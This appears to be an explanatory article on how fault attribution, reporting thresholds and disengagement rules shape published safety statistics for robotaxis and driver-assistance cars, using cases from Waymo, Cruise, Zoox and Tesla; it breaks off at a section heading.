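# How fault attribution shapes what AI incident statistics seem to show

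## How an incident becomes a statistic, and where fault enters

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system, such as a car, a chatbot or a program that manages servers, was involved and someone or something was harmed or nearly harmed. Regulators, companies and researchers count these events and publish the totals, often as a rate per mile or per use, and people use the rates to decide whether a system is safe enough to license, insure or ride in. Between the event and the published rate, someone usually has to say who or what was at fault, a step called fault attribution. If an operator blames a collision on another driver, the collision can be left out of the published rate. An investigator's finding that the software was at fault can lead to a recall.

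Most of the evidence on how this works comes from road vehicles. The engineering society SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the same levels in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report crashes. A Level 1 system helps with steering or speed, but not both at once. A Level 2 system handles both while a human supervises constantly. A Level 3 system does all of the driving in some conditions, but a human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle doesn't need that human within its set area and conditions, so a robotaxi can run with nobody at the wheel. A Level 5 vehicle would be able to drive anywhere. Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems (ADS).

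The level of automation determines who can be blamed for a crash. With a Level 2 car, that always includes the human supervising it, while with a driverless robotaxi it includes only the software, the company behind it and whoever else was on the road.

### From the event to the published figure

In an invented case, a robotaxi is driving at 30 mph on a city street when a plastic bag blows across its lane. The software misclassifies the bag as a solid object and brakes hard. The driver behind, who has been following a little too closely, rear-ends the robotaxi.

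Nobody has to report this collision unless it meets a reporting trigger. NHTSA writes the federal trigger, and the company applies it using its own estimate of the damage. Since June 2025, a company has not had to report a crash in which another vehicle struck its robotaxi if it expects damage of no more than $1,000, no air bag deployed, nobody went to hospital, no vehicle was towed and no pedestrian or cyclist was hit. A crash that only scuffs the robotaxi's bumper therefore does not appear in the federal data, even if the software was at fault. NHTSA has to weigh the information it gains against the paperwork it imposes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) puts that paperwork at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version of the order. The company has an interest in not reporting, since a report can start an investigation.

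Suppose the damage is worse and the company files. Its staff now write the narrative, the free-text account of what happened, and they have lawsuits, permits and headlines to think about. In a real case close to the invented one, Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) (SGO stands for Standing General Order) describes a robotaxi in San Francisco that slowed as it was about to leave an intersection, "yielding to a flock of birds flying low", before an SUV ran into its rear. Waymo filed the report because a tow truck took the robotaxi away. The account is plausible, but it leaves out how hard the robotaxi braked and how closely the SUV was following, and a reader would need both to apportion the cause. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, treats many such reports as legal self-protection. He cites a company that had two robotaxis hit the same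 towed vehicle. The company blamed the vehicle being "improperly" positioned, and later issued a recall to fix the problem.

The company, a police officer, an academic or a database editor, depending on the scheme, then reduces the story to a cause code. In California the company fills in the state's collision form itself, and Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) shows how little a code can convey. A Waymo car in Los Angeles had stopped near the kerb because it judged the gap ahead too narrow. The test driver took over by pressing the accelerator, hit a parked car, and kept accelerating down a hill into three more vehicles. The form has boxes for inattention, obscured vision and vehicle code violations, but Waymo ticked "none apparent".

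Next, an analyst chooses which of the coded crashes to count. A company that publishes its own safety record may prefer to count only crashes it attributes to its vehicles. An insurer's figures depend on liability, because liability determines what the insurer pays. An investigator looking for a braking defect wants to count every crash in which the car braked, and would be interested in the plastic bag crash for the same reason the company would rather leave it out.

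The count then has to be divided by mileage, because ten crashes in 100,000 miles is a much higher rate than ten in 50 million. The company knows its mileage, but the federal order does not require it to report the figure, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the published counts are not adjusted for fleet size or distance. California does collect mileage from testing, and California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) gives more than 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025. The state's updated rules, announced in April in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also require mileage data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports.

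The last step is to compare the robotaxi's crash record with that of human drivers. Analysts have to choose which drivers, roads and crashes to use as the human baseline, and a company, a critic and an insurer may choose differently. Police records miss many minor collisions that a robotaxi company knows about, so a raw comparison tends to make human drivers look safer than they are. Filtering the robotaxi's crashes by fault but not the human ones biases the comparison in the robotaxi's favor.

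### Involvement, cause, contribution, liability and blame

People use the word "fault" for several different things, and in the plastic-bag case they come apart.

Involvement is the widest category. Under the federal definition, a vehicle is involved in a crash if it hits something, or if its steering, braking or acceleration contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's impact. If the driver behind had swerved round the robotaxi and hit a parked van, the robotaxi would count as involved even if it was undamaged.

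Causing is narrower. In its plainest sense, one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. By that test, the hard braking, the short following distance and the wind all caused the collision. When people talk about "the cause", they pick one of these and treat the rest as background, usually based on what they hope to fix or whom they hope to blame.

Analysts who want to avoid picking a single cause list contributing factors instead. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo take their definition of the term from the philosopher J. L. Mackie in their classification scheme, *Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*. A contributing factor is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome, although a different set could have produced it too. For example, a short circuit burns a house down if there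 is flammable material nearby and no firefighter to put the fire out, but a meteorite could also have burned it down. By this definition, the mistaken detection and the tailgating both contributed to the plastic-bag collision, though neither would have been enough alone. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that the list of such factors is potentially endless and that an analyst's choice of factors always depends on the purpose of the analysis. They include only what an observer could readily see at the time, which excludes, for instance, how many hours a driver had slept.

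Legal liability determines who pays. After a rear-end collision, it usually falls on the driver behind, who should have left room to stop. If both parties made mistakes, a court may divide the damages, but Koopman notes that the rules for dividing them vary dramatically between US states. A tally of liability from several states therefore mixes different standards. A settlement can also close a case without any finding on fault.

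Moral blame falls on people and depends on what they knew and what they could have done about it. The tailgater deserves a little. An engineer who had seen the software brake for fifty plastic bags and released it anyway would deserve more, even if no court ever considered the matter. Crash forms don't record moral blame, but readers can easily take a phrase like "not at fault" as a moral judgment when it may mean only that an insurer paid.

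### Initiating and responding roles

Waymo's researchers try to avoid the legal sense of fault by assigning roles. The initiator is the road user who first does something surprising that another road user must act on to avoid a conflict, and the responder is the one who must act. "Surprising" means contrary to what one would expect of a road user in those circumstances, whether or not anyone present felt surprised. The responder may also contribute to the crash by reacting late, compared with a model of human reactions, or by not reacting at all.

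In the framework, these roles are independent of legal fault. In its example, a car brakes suddenly for a child in the street and a tailgater runs into it. The braking car is the initiator, but the tailgater would typically carry all the legal fault. By the same reasoning, the robotaxi that brakes for a plastic bag is also an initiator. The role alone therefore doesn't show whether a car braked for a child or for litter, which is what a safety engineer most wants to know.

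Roles also depend on how the analyst divides the event. If car A pulls out at a junction, car B brakes for it and car C has to brake for B, then B is the responder in its conflict with A and the initiator in its conflict with C. But if B and C both have to respond to A's manoeuvre, A is the initiator in both conflicts, and B's record looks better because it initiated neither.

### One collision, four records

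The plastic-bag collision can enter the statistics in four ways. Suppose a fleet has ten such collisions in 10 million miles and no others.

| Record | Involvement rate, per million miles | At-fault rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| No incident (below the reporting trigger) | 0 | 0 |
| The other driver's fault | 1 | 0 |
| Shared cause | 1 | 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how the analyst treats shared cases |
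| System failure | 1 | 1 |

The cars behave identically in every row. The third row is the least stable because analysts may drop cases of shared fault, split them or count them in full, and they do not always publish the rule they used along with the rate.

Real collisions have moved between these rows. In April 2024, motorcyclists ran into the back of two test vehicles belonging to Zoox, a robotaxi developer. By Zoox's own account, one rider was accelerating, apparently to overtake, and the other was riding between lanes; in both cases the software braked unnecessarily hard. A rule of thumb that blames the rear driver would put both motorcyclists at fault. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded instead that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. One of the four fell outside the reporting order, so a count of mandatory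 reports would have missed it. Zoox had argued that neither braking problem was a defect, but it filed a recall in light of NHTSA's position.

The robotaxi company Cruise had a similar dispute. Investigators started from 7,632 hard-braking events, selected by measures such as deceleration rate, regardless of whether the braking was appropriate. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) found that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of them with injuries. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) listed eight collisions that might be related to the problem. Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and maintained that its cars braked unexpectedly far less often than human drivers do. Even if Cruise is right about this baseline, the ten crashes could still point to something worth fixing.

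One way to postpone the argument over fault is to count hard braking whatever its cause. In February 2026 the California DMV proposed that companies report any braking during testing that cuts speed by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. A test vehicle's hard stop for a plastic bag on such a road would be counted whether or not anyone was behind it. A hard stop for a child would be counted too, so the total would not separate needless stops from necessary ones.

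### What goes wrong with fault, and without it

An involvement rate ignores fault, so it counts harm that the system could do almost nothing to prevent, such as when a driver ploughs into a robotaxi waiting at a red light. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) offers some evidence of how common this is. The study reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the human drivers. When the software took the responder's place, it avoided the collision in 82% of simulations and made it less severe in another 10%. In the remaining 8%, the outcome was much the same, and in all of those another vehicle struck the Waymo from behind. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Waymo was simulating its own product and ran each scenario only once.

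The same result shows a problem with counting only at-fault crashes. A responder may well bear no legal fault, yet in these simulations a better responder prevented most of the fatal collisions. A count of at-fault crashes doesn't measure that skill. Koopman's earlier essay *The AV Blame Game* (2022) gives the example of an automated vehicle that meets a wrong-way driver and should pull over even though it has the right of way. The essay also imagines a vehicle that crashes twice as often as human drivers do, but whose crashes could all be proved in court to be someone else's fault. That vehicle would be twice as dangerous as a human driver, but its at-fault crash rate would be zero.

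Rear-end collisions are the hard case because they are the crashes a struck vehicle can least avoid, but its needless braking can also cause them. Excluding them all removes crashes in which the car braked for a plastic bag as well as those in which it stopped for a red light. An analyst who keeps them all still has to look at how the car braked to tell the two apart.

### Why most of the evidence comes from driving

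Robotaxis are one of the few uses of AI where anyone can test these choices against numbers. US companies must report robotaxi crashes, at least some of the mileage is public, and human drivers do the same task on the same streets, with police and insurers recording how often they crash. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares frameworks for AI incidents in general and finds much less consistency. Some definitions include near misses, while the EU AI Act's "serious incident" is based mainly on harm that has already happened. Reporting templates also handle cause differently. The European Commission's template includes an open question about the likely cause, whereas the one from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, distinguishes a direct cause from a contributing factor. Outsiders also seldom know how many tasks a chatbot or a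 coding agent has handled, or which human error rate would make a sensible comparison.

Even for road crashes, the evidence is thinner for Level 2 cars than for robotaxis. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and a manufacturer that receives little data from its cars may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. NHTSA cautions that a manufacturer with better remote data may therefore report more crashes than its rivals simply because it knows about more of them.

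## Disengagement reports: who decides that a takeover counts

Companies usually begin testing an automated vehicle with a trained driver behind the wheel, who takes over when the system fails or seems about to do something dangerous. Engineers call this switch to manual driving a disengagement. From 2014 until its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the requirement in April 2026, California made companies with testing permits report their disengagements every year. Anyone could divide a company's test miles by its disengagements, and the result, miles per disengagement, looked like a simple way to rank developers. It is a clear example of a safety statistic in which the company under scrutiny decided what to count.

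### What companies had to report

Under the old rule, a company had to report a disengagement when the technology failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. The company gave the date, place, vehicle and cause of each disengagement, and the monthly mileage of every test vehicle, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021). Only testing on California's public roads counted. The California DMV did not require disengagement reports for vehicles operating under a deployment permit, so the figures excluded a company's commercial robotaxi trips.

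Failures of the technology are easier to count than takeovers made for safety. If a sensor loses power, the car can detect the fault, alert the driver and log the event. A safety takeover depends on someone's judgement. The test driver may have a second or so to decide whether the car is about to do something dangerous. Afterwards the company's staff, who have the sensor logs and plenty of time, decide whether the driver needed to act. If they conclude that the driver was only being careful, they can leave the takeover out of the report, and outsiders are unlikely to hear of it.

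The California DMV and Waymo, one of the biggest testers, described the reporting rule differently. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo took California's definition to cover only certain safety-relevant disengagements. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 changes, describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". A company that left out its precautionary takeovers was therefore following the rule as Waymo read it, but underreporting by the DMV's description.

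Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each test identical cars on the same streets for 100,000 miles. In each fleet, the drivers take control 200 times: 20 times because a sensor or program has failed, 30 times because the car seems about to do something dangerous, and 150 times as a precaution, for example because children are playing near the kerb. Alder reports all 200, which gives 500 miles per disengagement. Birch leaves out the precautionary takeovers and reports 50, which gives 2,000. If Birch's engineers then run simulations and decide that the car would have recovered by itself in 20 of the 30 cases that seemed dangerous, Birch reports only 30 disengagements and its figure rises to 3,333, which makes its cars look almost seven times as good as Alder's.

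The figure also depends on how readily test drivers take over. If Alder tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt and the precautionary takeovers double to 300, its figure drops to 286 miles, although the software hasn't changed and the testing is probably safer. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake for a cyclist improves the figure, provided the car does brake. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that drivers may take over less as they come to trust a vehicle, so the disengagement rate can fall while the system stays the same. According to 9to5Google, Google told the DMV that it wasn't trying to minimise disengagements, since they helped its engineers find things to improve.

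Nine companies reported 2,578 disengagements for 2016, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo drove 635,868 miles, over 95% of the total, but reported only 124 of the disengagements. That is about 5,100 miles per disengagement for Waymo and fewer than 14 for the other eight companies combined, a gap of more than 350-fold. Waymo's cars were very likely better than most, but nobody can tell from the reports how much of the gap came from the software and how much from reporting habits or the roads each company chose. The reports did not record the type of road.

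The gaps were smaller later on. Over the 24 months from December 2017, *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* puts Waymo and Cruise at around 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles, Pony AI at 0.2 and Zoox at 0.6. The California DMV warned in February 2026 that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies, so these rates do not establish that Zoox's system was six times worse than Waymo's.

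Comparing disengagements with human drivers' crashes is even worse, because very few disengagements end in a crash. One of the studies reviewed in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found one accident for every 178 disengagements, and IEEE Spectrum reported that none of the disengagements in 2016 led to one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* nevertheless compares the lowest rate that any company achieved in 2019, 76 disengagements per million miles, with an estimated 4.7 crashes per million miles for cars across the United States.

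### How companies explained their takeovers

The company also decided what had caused each takeover. It could cite other road users, the weather, road works, or the car's perception (detecting what is around it) or planning (selecting its next move). Often several of these apply at once. Suppose a cyclist swerves round a pothole, the car doesn't slow down, and the test driver brakes. The company could attribute the takeover to a reckless cyclist, the road surface, or the software's failure to predict the swerve. All three explanations could be true, but only the last would add to a count of the system's weaknesses.

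Some companies gave too little detail in their disengagement reports. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, reported that eight companies, including Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, had to send the DMV clarifications of their 2017 reports. The group accused them of hiding behind technical jargon. The DMV evidently couldn't use the original descriptions, though vague writing doesn't prove that the companies meant to hide anything.

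Researchers tried to get round the problem by sorting the descriptions into categories of their own. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) summarises two of these studies. Banerjee and colleagues (2018) looked at a sample of Waymo's disengagements from 2014 to 2016 and found that the test driver had initiated about half of them and the car the other half. In a later sample of California reports, Boggs and colleagues (2020) found that humans had initiated only 25%. System issues, including perception and planning, caused more than half of disengagements overall, and 89% in the study by Boggs and colleagues:

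| Cause, in Boggs and colleagues' sample | Share of disengagements |
|---|---|
| Planning | 35% |
| Hardware and software | 26% |
| Perception | 21% |
| Control | 7% |
| Everything else | 11% |

If those shares are roughly right, bad weather and reckless drivers explain few of the takeovers that companies reported. But the researchers could only sort what the companies had written. If a company left out a takeover, or blamed a planning error on a cyclist, re-sorting the reports would not necessarily reveal it. The difference between "more than half" and 89% may also reflect the samples and categories more than any change in the cars, particularly because some companies did not clearly separate human from automatic takeovers before 2018.

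Another study reviewed in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* found that manual disengagements stayed frequent while automatic ones declined. The review takes this as a sign that people still didn't trust the technology. But a car can only hand over control for a problem it has detected, so if it misjudges a gap without detecting the error, the human has to initiate the takeover. A high manual rate could therefore mean that drivers are nervous or that the system fails to detect its own mistakes, and the reports give no reliable way to tell which. California's measure of reaction time was no help with undetected mistakes, because it started when the car alerted the driver to a failure.

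### Google's simulated contacts

Google, whose car project later became Waymo, tried to separate necessary takeovers from precautionary ones in its 2015 disengagement report. Its engineers took situations in which a test driver had intervened and simulated what the car would have done otherwise. If the simulated car touched anything, they counted a simulated contact.

The report covered 424,331 miles on public roads, a figure Fortune (2016) also gives. 9to5Google counted 69 takeovers for safety reasons, of which 13 would have ended in contact. That count excludes takeovers after technology failures, which Google listed separately. Robohub's *Google's detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved problem of robocars* (2016) quotes Chris Urmson, who headed engineering on the project, as attributing three of the 13 to another driver's reckless behaviour and noting that two involved traffic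 cones. 9to5Google includes both cone cases among the ten contacts for which the car would have been responsible.

| What an analyst counts | Events | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers for safety reasons | 69 | 6,150 |
| Simulated contacts | 13 | 32,641 |
| Simulated contacts not attributed to another driver | 10 | 42,433 |
| The same, leaving out traffic cones | 8 | 53,041 |

The bottom figure is more than eight times the top one, although the driving is the same. There are reasons for each step, since hitting a cone is less serious than hitting a person, and a test driver who takes over needlessly hasn't revealed a fault in the car. But if the simulated car misses a child by a few centimetres, the takeover isn't counted in the second row because there was no contact. The simulation also requires assumptions about how other people would have behaved. If the simulated pedestrian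 jumps out of the way in time, there is no contact. Google both chose the assumptions and reported the result.

A better automated driver might still have avoided the three contacts attributed to reckless drivers. To find out, an analyst would have to put another driver in the car's place, which is what reference driver models are for. Urmson used the word "caused", whereas 9to5Google described the car as "at fault" in the other ten cases. 9to5Google thus turned an engineer's account of who caused a simulated event into a finding of fault, although there had been no crash for the police or an insurer to assess.

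Fortune reported in January 2016 that Google's cars had been in 17 accidents and that Google "was never at fault". But Google's own simulations indicated that its cars would have caused about ten contacts if the test drivers had not taken over. The clean at-fault record therefore reflects the cars and the test drivers together, and is weak evidence of how the cars would have done alone.

Waymo used the method again in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, covering more than 6.1 million miles. This time it described every actual contact and every takeover whose simulation ended in contact with another road user, regardless of fault. This is a fairer way to publish such results because readers can decide for themselves whether to filter by fault.

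### What replaced disengagements

The California DMV's new regulations were approved on 28 April 2026. In explaining them, the DMV wrote that it "no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful metric of automated driving system safety performance". It accepted the industry's argument that test drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons, and that counting these takeovers is a poor way to tell whether the system failed.

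That is a sound objection to ranking companies by miles per disengagement, but a weaker reason to stop collecting the descriptions. When a test driver corrects a car's mistake in time to prevent a crash, the mistake doesn't appear in crash reports. In a June 2025 letter, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency had asked the DMV to keep publishing disengagement reports and to add each event's location so that independent researchers could look for patterns (SFMTA, 2025).

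Companies must now report system failures during tests with a driver. For driverless tests, they must report immobilizations, in which a vehicle gets stuck and needs human help. They must also report hard braking above the threshold that the DMV proposed in February. Police officers can issue notices of noncompliance when they see an automated vehicle apparently break a traffic law. The new rules make mileage reports monthly and extend them to commercial deployment, which the old disengagement reports left out.

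Most of this reporting starts 120 days after the regulations take effect. If they took effect on the day of approval, the obligation began on 26 August, and by early December the new data could cover little more than three months. The latest full-year mileage, the 9 million test miles to November 2025, so still comes from the old system. The rules may also change, as the California Teamsters union has vowed legal action, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog.

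### A bad decision by a working system

California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the final regulations, uses a new term for a reportable failure: "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". It defines this as a malfunction in the automated driving system, or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. The definition includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". A company has to report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to such a failure.

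Suppose a test car misjudges the speed of an oncoming van and starts to turn left across its path. The sensors and computers are all working, and the test driver brakes just in time. Under the old rule, the company clearly had to report this, because safe operation required the driver to act. Under the new rule, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned, because the software did what its developers had built it to do, even though it did it badly. The company could add that the software might handle the same turn well a minute later, so it was still able to drive "on a sustained basis".

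There is a case for the opposite reading. Driving into the path of a van is degraded performance in any ordinary sense. The regulations' list of causes includes software issues and the actions of other road users, and it would be odd to list other road users' actions if only broken equipment counted. The California DMV also says it wants to capture safety-critical failures, and this near miss was critical to safety.

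The narrow reading still seems to fit the wording better, because the definition begins with a malfunction and the examples of degraded performance fall under it. The DMV could settle the question with a sentence of guidance. Until it does, each company will decide for itself, and two companies could again report different numbers for the same driving.

| Why the test driver took over | Old rule | New rule |
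|---|---|---|
| A sensor lost power | Report | Report |
| The car began to turn across an oncoming van, with all its equipment working | Report | Unclear, probably no report |
| Another driver ran a red light and the test driver had to brake | Report | No report, unless the system had also failed |
| Company policy was to take over near schools | Disputed | No report |

The other new measures could also miss the turn across the van. The hard-braking rule covers braking by the automated system, but here the human braked. Immobilization reports apply to driverless tests. The near miss might leave no public record unless a police officer saw the turn and treated it as a violation. If planning problems still account for anything like the 35% of disengagements that Boggs and colleagues found, this would be a serious loss of information.

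The new rule does close one old loophole. Companies must report every system failure, whatever their simulations predict would have happened, so Birch could no longer use simulations to cut its count from 50 to 30. The DMV can also demand up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before a failure. But it is harder for the DMV to request data on a takeover that a company has decided not to report, and companies have a reason to keep the count low because they must submit a year's worth of failures when they apply to test without a driver.

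### Stuck cars, hard braking and police notices

Companies still have some discretion in reporting immobilizations. In a second letter, in December 2025, SFMTA (2025) objected that the draft definition applied to cars stopped in an "active travel lane" and left companies to decide which lanes were active. The agency also worried that a company might not count a car that was waiting for instructions from remote staff. San Francisco's emergency crews had waited up to 90 minutes for someone to come and deal with a stopped vehicle. On the final reporting form, the company itself still reports whether the car was interfering with an "active emergency".

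Hard braking is less open to dispute, since a company only has to compare measurements with a threshold. The company must also report what the system perceived as the reason for braking, and one option is "no recognized object". That could help investigators find needless stops, but it records what the system perceived, even if that was wrong. For the robotaxi in the plastic-bag collision, the company would probably report an object on the road. The DMV dropped an earlier proposal to make companies describe all the contributing factors, saying this would take too much manual work.

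The DMV defends the 35 mph cut-off by arguing that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads and that a lower cut-off would include many harmless stops. But SFMTA pointed out that almost no streets in San Francisco meet the cut-off, although more automated driving has taken place there than anywhere else in California.

Notices of noncompliance, available since 1 July 2026, let someone outside the company make the first decision. An officer who sees an apparent violation fills in a form, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The form relies heavily on a written narrative, and SFMTA warned that officers might have to return to the station to complete it. A low number of notices could mean that the cars obey the law, or that officers don't fill in the form because it is too much trouble.

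## Federal crash reports: what must be filed and who tells the story

California's disengagement reports covered mistakes that a test driver caught in time. Once a car crashes, anywhere in the country, a federal reporting order applies, which began as NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). NHTSA wanted early warning of defects, but researchers also use the reports to study robotaxi safety because no other national scheme requires them. The order defines precisely which crashes a company must report but doesn't require anyone to decide who was at fault, so readers have to work that out, mostly from the company's own account.

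### Who has to report a crash

The order applies only to the vehicle manufacturers, makers of automation equipment and operators of automated fleets that NHTSA has served with it. NHTSA put their number at 106 in 2026. Private owners don't have to report anything under the order. A company's duty to report begins when it has notice of a crash, whether from the car's data, a customer, a lawsuit or a news story. It can't withhold a report because it hasn't verified the facts.

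The original order had two main parts. Request 1 covered serious crashes of both automated and Level 2 vehicles. A crash counted as serious if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, a vehicle needed a tow, or the crash involved a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Companies had to report these crashes within one day and send an update on the tenth day. Request 2 required monthly reports of all other crashes of automated vehicles, however slight the damage, but not of Level 2 vehicles. Companies therefore had to report a robotaxi crash that only scratched a bumper but not the same crash in a Level 2 car, so comparing the two totals makes robotaxis look worse than they are.

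Under both requests, a company also has to report some crashes in which its vehicle touched nothing, because a vehicle that allegedly contributed to someone else's collision counts as involved. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that it made the definition broad and objective so that companies wouldn't have to make subjective judgement calls. The definition avoids those calls when there is contact or an allegation. But suppose a robotaxi stops abruptly, the car behind it stops too, and a third car hits the second. If nobody complains, the robotaxi company has to judge for itself whether its vehicle's braking contributed to the crash, before there is any record for others to check.

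### The 30-second window

A crash is reportable only if the automated or Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. Without such a window, a system that handed control back one second before every impact would have no reportable crashes. NHTSA says it chose 30 seconds because a handover between car and human takes time and because drivers may be confused about whether they or the car is driving. The current version of the order also counts a failed attempt to switch the system on during those 30 seconds.

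In its own safety figures, Tesla counts a crash against its Autopilot driver assistance if the system was active within five seconds of the impact, compared with 30 seconds under the federal rule. Suppose Autopilot steers badly into a bend, and the driver takes over, struggles for eight seconds and hits a barrier. The crash falls inside the federal window but outside Tesla's. Tesla then counts it in the crash rate it publishes for its cars without Autopilot, which is the rate Autopilot is compared against.

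In an invented example, a manufacturer's cars drive 100 million miles with driver assistance and 100 million without it. Ten crashes happen with the system active at some point in the five seconds before impact, four happen five to 30 seconds after the driver takes over, and 16 happen in ordinary manual driving.

| Window | Crashes counted as assisted | Crashes counted as manual | Assisted rate compared with manual |
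|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 10 | 20 | 50% lower |
| 30 seconds | 14 | 16 | 12.5% lower |

The longer window isn't always fairer, because it also includes crashes that a human caused after taking over, like the Waymo test driver's in Los Angeles. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the insurance institute IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of 977 incidents involving Level 4 vehicles. They found that in 107 of them a human had been driving for longer than a last-moment avoidance manoeuvre would take. Analysts have to look in the narrative to find out who or what was driving at the moment of impact. The federal files would be more useful if they recorded this separately, because analysts could then apply whichever window they preferred.

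The choice of window matters most for Level 2 cars and test vehicles with a driver, because a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel usually has no one to take over just before a crash.

### What changed in June 2025

The third amended order, in force since 16 June 2025, raised the thresholds and relaxed the deadlines. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, and a tow alone no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable. The $1,000 damage threshold for minor crashes doesn't apply if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved.

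| Crash | Original order (2021) | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi bumps a parked car, $300 damage | Monthly report | Monthly report |
| Another car bumps a robotaxi, $300 damage | Monthly report | No report |
| Robotaxi swerves and another car hits a pole to avoid it, $300 damage | Monthly report | No report |
| Robotaxi brakes for a pedestrian and the car behind hits it, $3,000 damage, no injury or tow | Report within one day | Monthly report |
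| Level 2 car crashes and needs a tow, no injury or air bag | Report within one day | No report |

NHTSA says it wanted to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated vehicle, since reports of minor bumps seldom lead to an investigation. But the wording doesn't require the automated vehicle to have been stationary, so it also filters out minor cases like the plastic-bag collision. NHTSA acknowledges that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle isn't moving, and relies on more severe crashes, complaints and media reports to reveal such problems.

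The new threshold sorts minor crashes by who struck whom, which many people treat as a rough guide to fault, though it isn't formally a fault filter. Suppose a fleet has 100 minor two-vehicle collisions a year, and its robotaxis are the striking vehicle in ten of them. Under the old rules, the company reported all 100, and its robotaxis were the striking vehicle in 10% of the reports. Under the new rules, it reports only those ten, so the share rises to 100%. A reader could conclude from the total that the fleet had become far safer, or from the share that its driving had become far worse. Any trend that spans June 2025 has this problem to some degree.

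The duty to update reports has also shrunk. Companies used to have to update any report when they learned something materially new. Now they must do so only for serious crashes, and only for certain fields, including the narrative.

### No box for fault

The federal form has fields for which parts of each vehicle made contact, what the vehicles were doing before the crash, how badly anyone was hurt, whether air bags deployed and which vehicles needed a tow. It has no field for a finding of fault. That is sensible for an early-warning system, because the company files within days, usually before any court or insurer has decided who was at fault.

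People who want to know about fault therefore have to infer it from either the coded fields or the narrative. The contact fields are harder to slant than the narrative, but they can still mislead. If a van reverses into the front of a stopped robotaxi, the robotaxi has front damage, just as it would if it had driven into the van. NHTSA also warns that a vehicle may have hit more than one object and have damage in several places. The narrative can clear up such cases, but its author works for one of the parties.

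### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

In San Francisco that evening, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise explained in its recall notice the following month that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, which made the car start pulling out of traffic instead of staying where it was.

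The human driver clearly caused the first collision. Determining whether a better driver in the robotaxi's place could have avoided the second would require simulation. But the software caused the dragging, and a person who knew that someone was under the car would not have driven on.

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) gave Cruise one day to report the crash. According to federal prosecutors, Cruise employees knew by the next morning that the robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian, but the report Cruise sent to NHTSA that day left this out. Anyone reading the report would have blamed the human driver for the crash. The crash would have counted towards Cruise's involvement rate because the robotaxi had hit a pedestrian, but an at-fault rate would have excluded it, along with the most serious software failure in the case.

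Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty in a consent order with NHTSA in September 2024. That November, in an agreement with the US Department of Justice, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Teoh and colleagues count the crash as one of two that were enough to shut down a company's automated driving programme.

Regulators and prosecutors did find out, which is some evidence that the order's penalties are a real threat. But this was a notorious crash with a badly injured victim and video from the car. For a minor collision with no witnesses who care enough to complain, the company's narrative may be the only account anyone outside the company reads.

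### What a language model found in the narratives

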